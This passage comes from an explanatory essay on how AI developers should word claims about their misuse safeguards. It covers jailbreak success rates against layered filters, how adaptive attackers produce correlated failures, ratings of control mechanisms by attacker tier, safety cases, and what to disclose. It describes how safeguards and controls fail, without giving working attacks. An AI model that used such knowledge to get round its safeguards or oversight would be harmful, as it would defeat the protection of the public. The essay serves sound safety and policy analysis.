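Adding a different kind of layer therefore seems to help more than adding another AI checker. But nobody in Yang's test was adapting to the defenses, and a person who knew the fixed rules could evade them. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in a set of cases they weren't designed for, so even a fairly independent layer can be weak.

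Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against adaptive attackers, first one at a time and then assembled. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more got through the assembled system than one would predict by combining the separate results. The strongest safeguard let through 3% against one automated attacker and 19% against another, even though the second had only a thirtieth of the search budget.

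Those tests used small, older models, so the percentages don't carry over to today's best systems. But it probably still holds that a developer should test the whole system against more than one kind of attacker before making a claim about it.

### One system, two claims

In the invented example, 0.1% of casual attempts succeed. If people make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, whether the attempts come from one person or 1,000. A popular chatbot could easily receive that many in a day, so the developer could accurately claim to block 99.9% of casual attempts even if at least one probably succeeded that day.

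A determined attacker can look for a method that weakens all three layers. Suppose attempts with it get past the first layer 60% of the time, the second 80% and the third 90%. Then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 43%, get past all three. With two independent attempts, the attacker has about a 68% chance of at least one success. Getting 50 useful answers would take about 116 attempts, compared with about 50,000 for casual attackers.

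Pooling the developer's results will hide this difference. Suppose one attempt in 100 comes from a determined attacker. On average, the three layers then let through 10.5%, 10.7% and 10.8% of attempts. Multiplying these averages gives 0.12% as the share of attempts that gets past all three layers, but the true share is 0.53%, over four times as high. Determined attackers account for about 81% of those successes. Mixing the two kinds of attacker makes the layers' failures correlated, even though in this example the layers fail independently for each kind.

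The developer should therefore make two claims about the same system:

> Our three layers together block about 99.9% of single attempts by people who copy public jailbreaks. Across 1,000 such attempts, at least one will probably succeed.

> We do not claim to stop a skilled attacker who adapts to all three layers. In our tests, 43% of such attempts succeeded.

### Twenty mechanisms, three tiers

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) estimates how quickly protection weakens as attackers become more capable. It rates 20 mechanisms that governments or companies could use to control running AI models. Six monitor use, for example by counting how much text each customer generates. Seven verify facts such as which model is running. The other seven enforce rules through means such as output filters, rate limits and account suspensions.

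The ratings for attackers who are ordinary users of a model were as follows:

| Rating | Low-capability users | Medium-capability users | High-capability users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Partial | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Inadequate | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Not applicable | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The decline is steepest for enforcement. All seven enforcement mechanisms are adequate against low-capability users, but only licensing is adequate against the medium tier, and none is adequate against the high tier, which includes intelligence services and sophisticated criminal networks. Output filtering offers only partial protection against the medium and high tiers.

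Of the three mechanisms that remain adequate against the high tier, two count usage, and the third signs records of the tools a model has used so that users can't forge them. None of them blocks harmful answers. They could help an investigator afterwards, but a company couldn't rely on them to prevent harm.

These ratings are Ansari's judgments alone, based on academic work and on keyword searches of documentation that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published by May 2026. Ansari didn't attack any systems to produce them. When unsure, Ansari generally chose the lower rating. When companies had built a mechanism in different ways, Ansari usually rated the most protective version, so a particular company's version may be worse.

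A second person re-rated seven of the mechanisms, but only for how ready they are to use. Nobody independently checked the ratings for each type of attacker. The downward trend is believable because it matches what testers find when they attack real models, but another careful rater could easily have arrived at 11, 7 and 2.

A company also can't treat 13 adequate mechanisms as 13 independent layers. Rate limits, licensing and suspensions all depend on knowing who the customer is, so one convincing false identity could weaken all three. Users are the easiest attackers to control, but Ansari rated none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a state that runs the model on its own computers.

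### What a sound claim contains

A claim about safeguards should let a reader work out which attackers it covers and what would prove it wrong. The example in this table is invented.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| What is protected | Use of the public chatbot, version 4, on accounts with all filters on |
| The attacker's resources and access | One person with no biology degree, up to $1,000 and an ordinary account |
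| Time allowed | 40 hours within a month |
| Outcome prevented, and how reliably | Useful answers to half of 50 questions about known biological weapons; fewer than 1 in 20 such people should get them |
| Evidence, and who produced it | 60 testers recruited by an outside laboratory and paid by the developer; none succeeded |
| Tiers excluded, and why | Skilled teams, because two of the five teams tested succeeded within a week |
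| Residual risk | A team could publish its method, and novices could use it until the developer fixes the filter |
| What voids the claim | March 1, 2027, a change to the model or its filters, or a published method that works |

Engineers in other fields put this kind of reasoning into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the British defense ministry's definition, which requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given environment". When the danger is misuse, that environment includes the attackers.

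DeepMind describes two forms of safety case. A developer can argue that its model lacks the dangerous ability, in which case it matters much less who uses the model. If the model has the ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep people from using it, and that argument covers only the attackers the developer has considered.

The AI Security Institute sets out five steps for the second kind of argument. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments, and then decides whether all of this is enough. The institute wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered.

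The size of a test limits how strong the resulting claim can be. If 60 testers all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of similar people would succeed, which is the source of the "1 in 20" in the table. To support the 0.1% figure in the chatbot example directly, the developer would need about 3,000 independent attempts on the assembled system with no successes. Testing each layer on a few hundred attempts and multiplying the results is much cheaper, so developers have a financial reason to assume independence.

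The AI Security Institute acknowledges that testing everything together isn't always practical. If a company keeps banning its testers, for example, they spend most of their time opening new accounts. In their example safety case, Clymer and colleagues therefore test all the other safeguards together. The testers keep their accounts, but the researchers tell them when they would have lost one and add a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. Adding hours is safer than multiplying pass rates because it doesn't assume that the filters fail independently.

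Clymer and colleagues also require the developer to justify an exclusion. Their case covers only novices, so it includes a separate claim that the model can't push risk above the acceptable level in any other way. Experts have to support that claim with capability test results. By the same standard, a developer that leaves out skilled teams should show that its model wouldn't help them much, or admit that the risk from them remains.

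They also argue that the safeguards will stay in place, partly because nobody outside the company seems both motivated and able to remove them. That may be reasonable for a model that mainly helps novices, but for a model that a state wants to steal, it would be the weakest part of the case.

A claim also needs an end date, because attackers keep learning. In the example, the developer promises to correct any problem within a month of noticing that risk is rising toward the limit. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because each attempt at causing harm takes a long time. They describe the one-month period as arbitrary, and it would be far too long if a jailbreak let somebody do serious damage within days.

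### Three published claims, rewritten

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it described the standard as "suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers". That phrase covered both theft and misuse, although the company had different attackers in mind for each. A more precise version would separate them:

> As of May 2025, our security is meant to keep hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and employees without access to the relevant systems from copying the weights of Claude Opus 4. It is not meant to stop states that target us, or employees who have that access.

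> Our misuse safeguards are meant to keep people with basic technical backgrounds from using a universal jailbreak to get extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are not meant to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few requests, or misuse in other fields.

Anthropic had published nearly all of this. The same announcement lists the limits on misuse and mentions that protections against more sophisticated insiders still needed work. But someone who reads only the original phrase could reasonably conclude that a skilled criminal team would have trouble jailbreaking the model for any harmful purpose.

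To complete the rewritten claims, Anthropic would have to add the attackers' budgets, how long they have, and how often it expects them to succeed. The announcement mentions more than 100 security controls, but readers can't judge from that number whether the controls would stop a gang with $1 million.

Google gives an example of what a developer might conclude from its tests: "threat actors are unlikely to be able to circumvent safeguards". It is a model sentence in a policy, not a statement about a particular product, but companies may well use it as a template. It doesn't specify which threat actors, how long they would try or how unlikely success is. With invented test results, a better template would be:

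> In August 2026, ten outside testers experienced in jailbreaking each spent 40 hours on this model. None found a method that worked on more than half of 50 questions about known biological weapons. We cannot rule out that up to a quarter of similarly skilled people would find one in that time. We did not test teams or people with inside help. This claim expires on February 1, 2027, or earlier if we change the model or its filters, or if someone publishes a method that works.

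The company has to make the admission about a quarter of people because it had so few testers. With 60 testers, as in the table above, it could replace "a quarter" with "5%".

If a release also relies on the argument about marginal risk, the developer should state that argument separately, because it isn't evidence that the model's own safeguards work.

The standard that Timm and colleagues propose comes with its own warning: "Meeting this Minimal Standard does not guarantee a secure model". The danger is that a company will advertise that it passed and leave out the warning. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol had a clean result, could write:

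> In July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques on GPT-5.6 Sol and found none that worked on at least 75% of requests in any of five fields. FAR.AI did not test attackers who adapt to the model's responses. Before launch, British government experts who could adapt their attacks found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks. We fixed those, but expect experts could find others.

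The last two sentences make the claim much less impressive, but they contain what a bank or hospital would most want to know when deciding how much to spend on its own defenses.

### Could naming a gap help attackers?

If a company says it doesn't defend against some kind of attack, attackers may try it. The risk is greater when the statement is more specific. An intelligence service learns almost nothing from a company's admission that it can't stop intelligence services, but a company that published the topics its filter doesn't recognize would tell people what to ask.

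The case for secrecy also depends on what an attacker could find out alone. Anyone with an account can test a chatbot's filters, often for very little money, so keeping quiet about them protects less than it seems to. Companies have a better case for keeping secret which employees can copy the weights, because an outsider can't easily test that.

As in the nuclear industry, a company can usually publish the scope of a claim and keep the details private. Only auditors would see the working attacks, the results for each layer and the list of known weaknesses. The AI Security Institute similarly recommends that developers share their full justification with relevant outsiders and potentially publish a redacted version. Timm and colleagues took this approach, publishing shortened examples of successful jailbreaks and sending the full transcripts only to the affected companies.

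But auditors can leak or be hacked. The British security think tank RUSI (2026) studied the access that companies give to outside evaluators. Louise Marie Hurel, who co-wrote the study, warned that the security risks of this access "remain poorly mapped and inadequately standardised", according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. An auditor that held details of five AI companies' weaknesses would be an attractive target for a state. Companies could reduce this risk by letting auditors read the most sensitive findings on company premises without taking copies.

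Secrecy also harms others. If a government wrongly believes that AI companies can keep out foreign spies, it has less reason to help them. Other companies may also prepare for the wrong attackers.

### Could exclusions become excuses?

Once a company has written "we do not defend against states", it may feel free to stop trying to defend against them. It could also keep adding exclusions until the claim is easy to meet. A claim that covers only attackers who give up after one attempt would be nearly worthless, even though it would be precise and true.

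Stating the residual risk is the best protection against a claim that is accurate but misleading. In the earlier invented example with 1,000 novices, 20 small teams and three states, novices accounted for only about 5% of the risk that remained after safeguards. A developer could have made an accurate claim about novices without mentioning the other 95%. If it had to publish even a rough estimate for the tiers it excluded, readers would see that the claim left out most of the remaining risk.

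Each exclusion should also come with a checkable reason and a condition for reconsidering it. For example, capability tests can contradict the claim that "states could already do this without our model." "Defending against states is too expensive" may be true, but it doesn't reduce the risk, so the company should also explain why it is training or releasing the model anyway.

Vague claims leave room for excuses too, whereas a written exclusion at least gives critics a chance to object before anything goes wrong.

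### Are the tiers too precise?

A figure such as "$1,000 and 40 hours" is more precise than the evidence supports, since nobody knows whether an attacker with $1,100 and 45 hours would succeed. Clymer and colleagues call their own risk calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They also warn that if developers respond to uncertainty with very pessimistic assumptions, the resulting false alarms may burden companies unnecessarily.

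Developers can avoid much of the false precision by reporting the test itself. "Sixty people tried for 40 hours and none succeeded" is a fact, and readers can judge how far it applies to an attacker with more time. A label such as "resistant to OC3" adds a judgment about whether those 60 people resemble OC3 attackers, so developers should give the label only alongside the test. When they have to estimate, a range is better than a single number.

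Replacing the numbers with words wouldn't remove the uncertainty. "Unlikely" could mean a 2% chance to the engineer who writes it and a 25% chance to the official who reads it. A developer that can't say even roughly which it means probably hasn't tested enough to make the claim.
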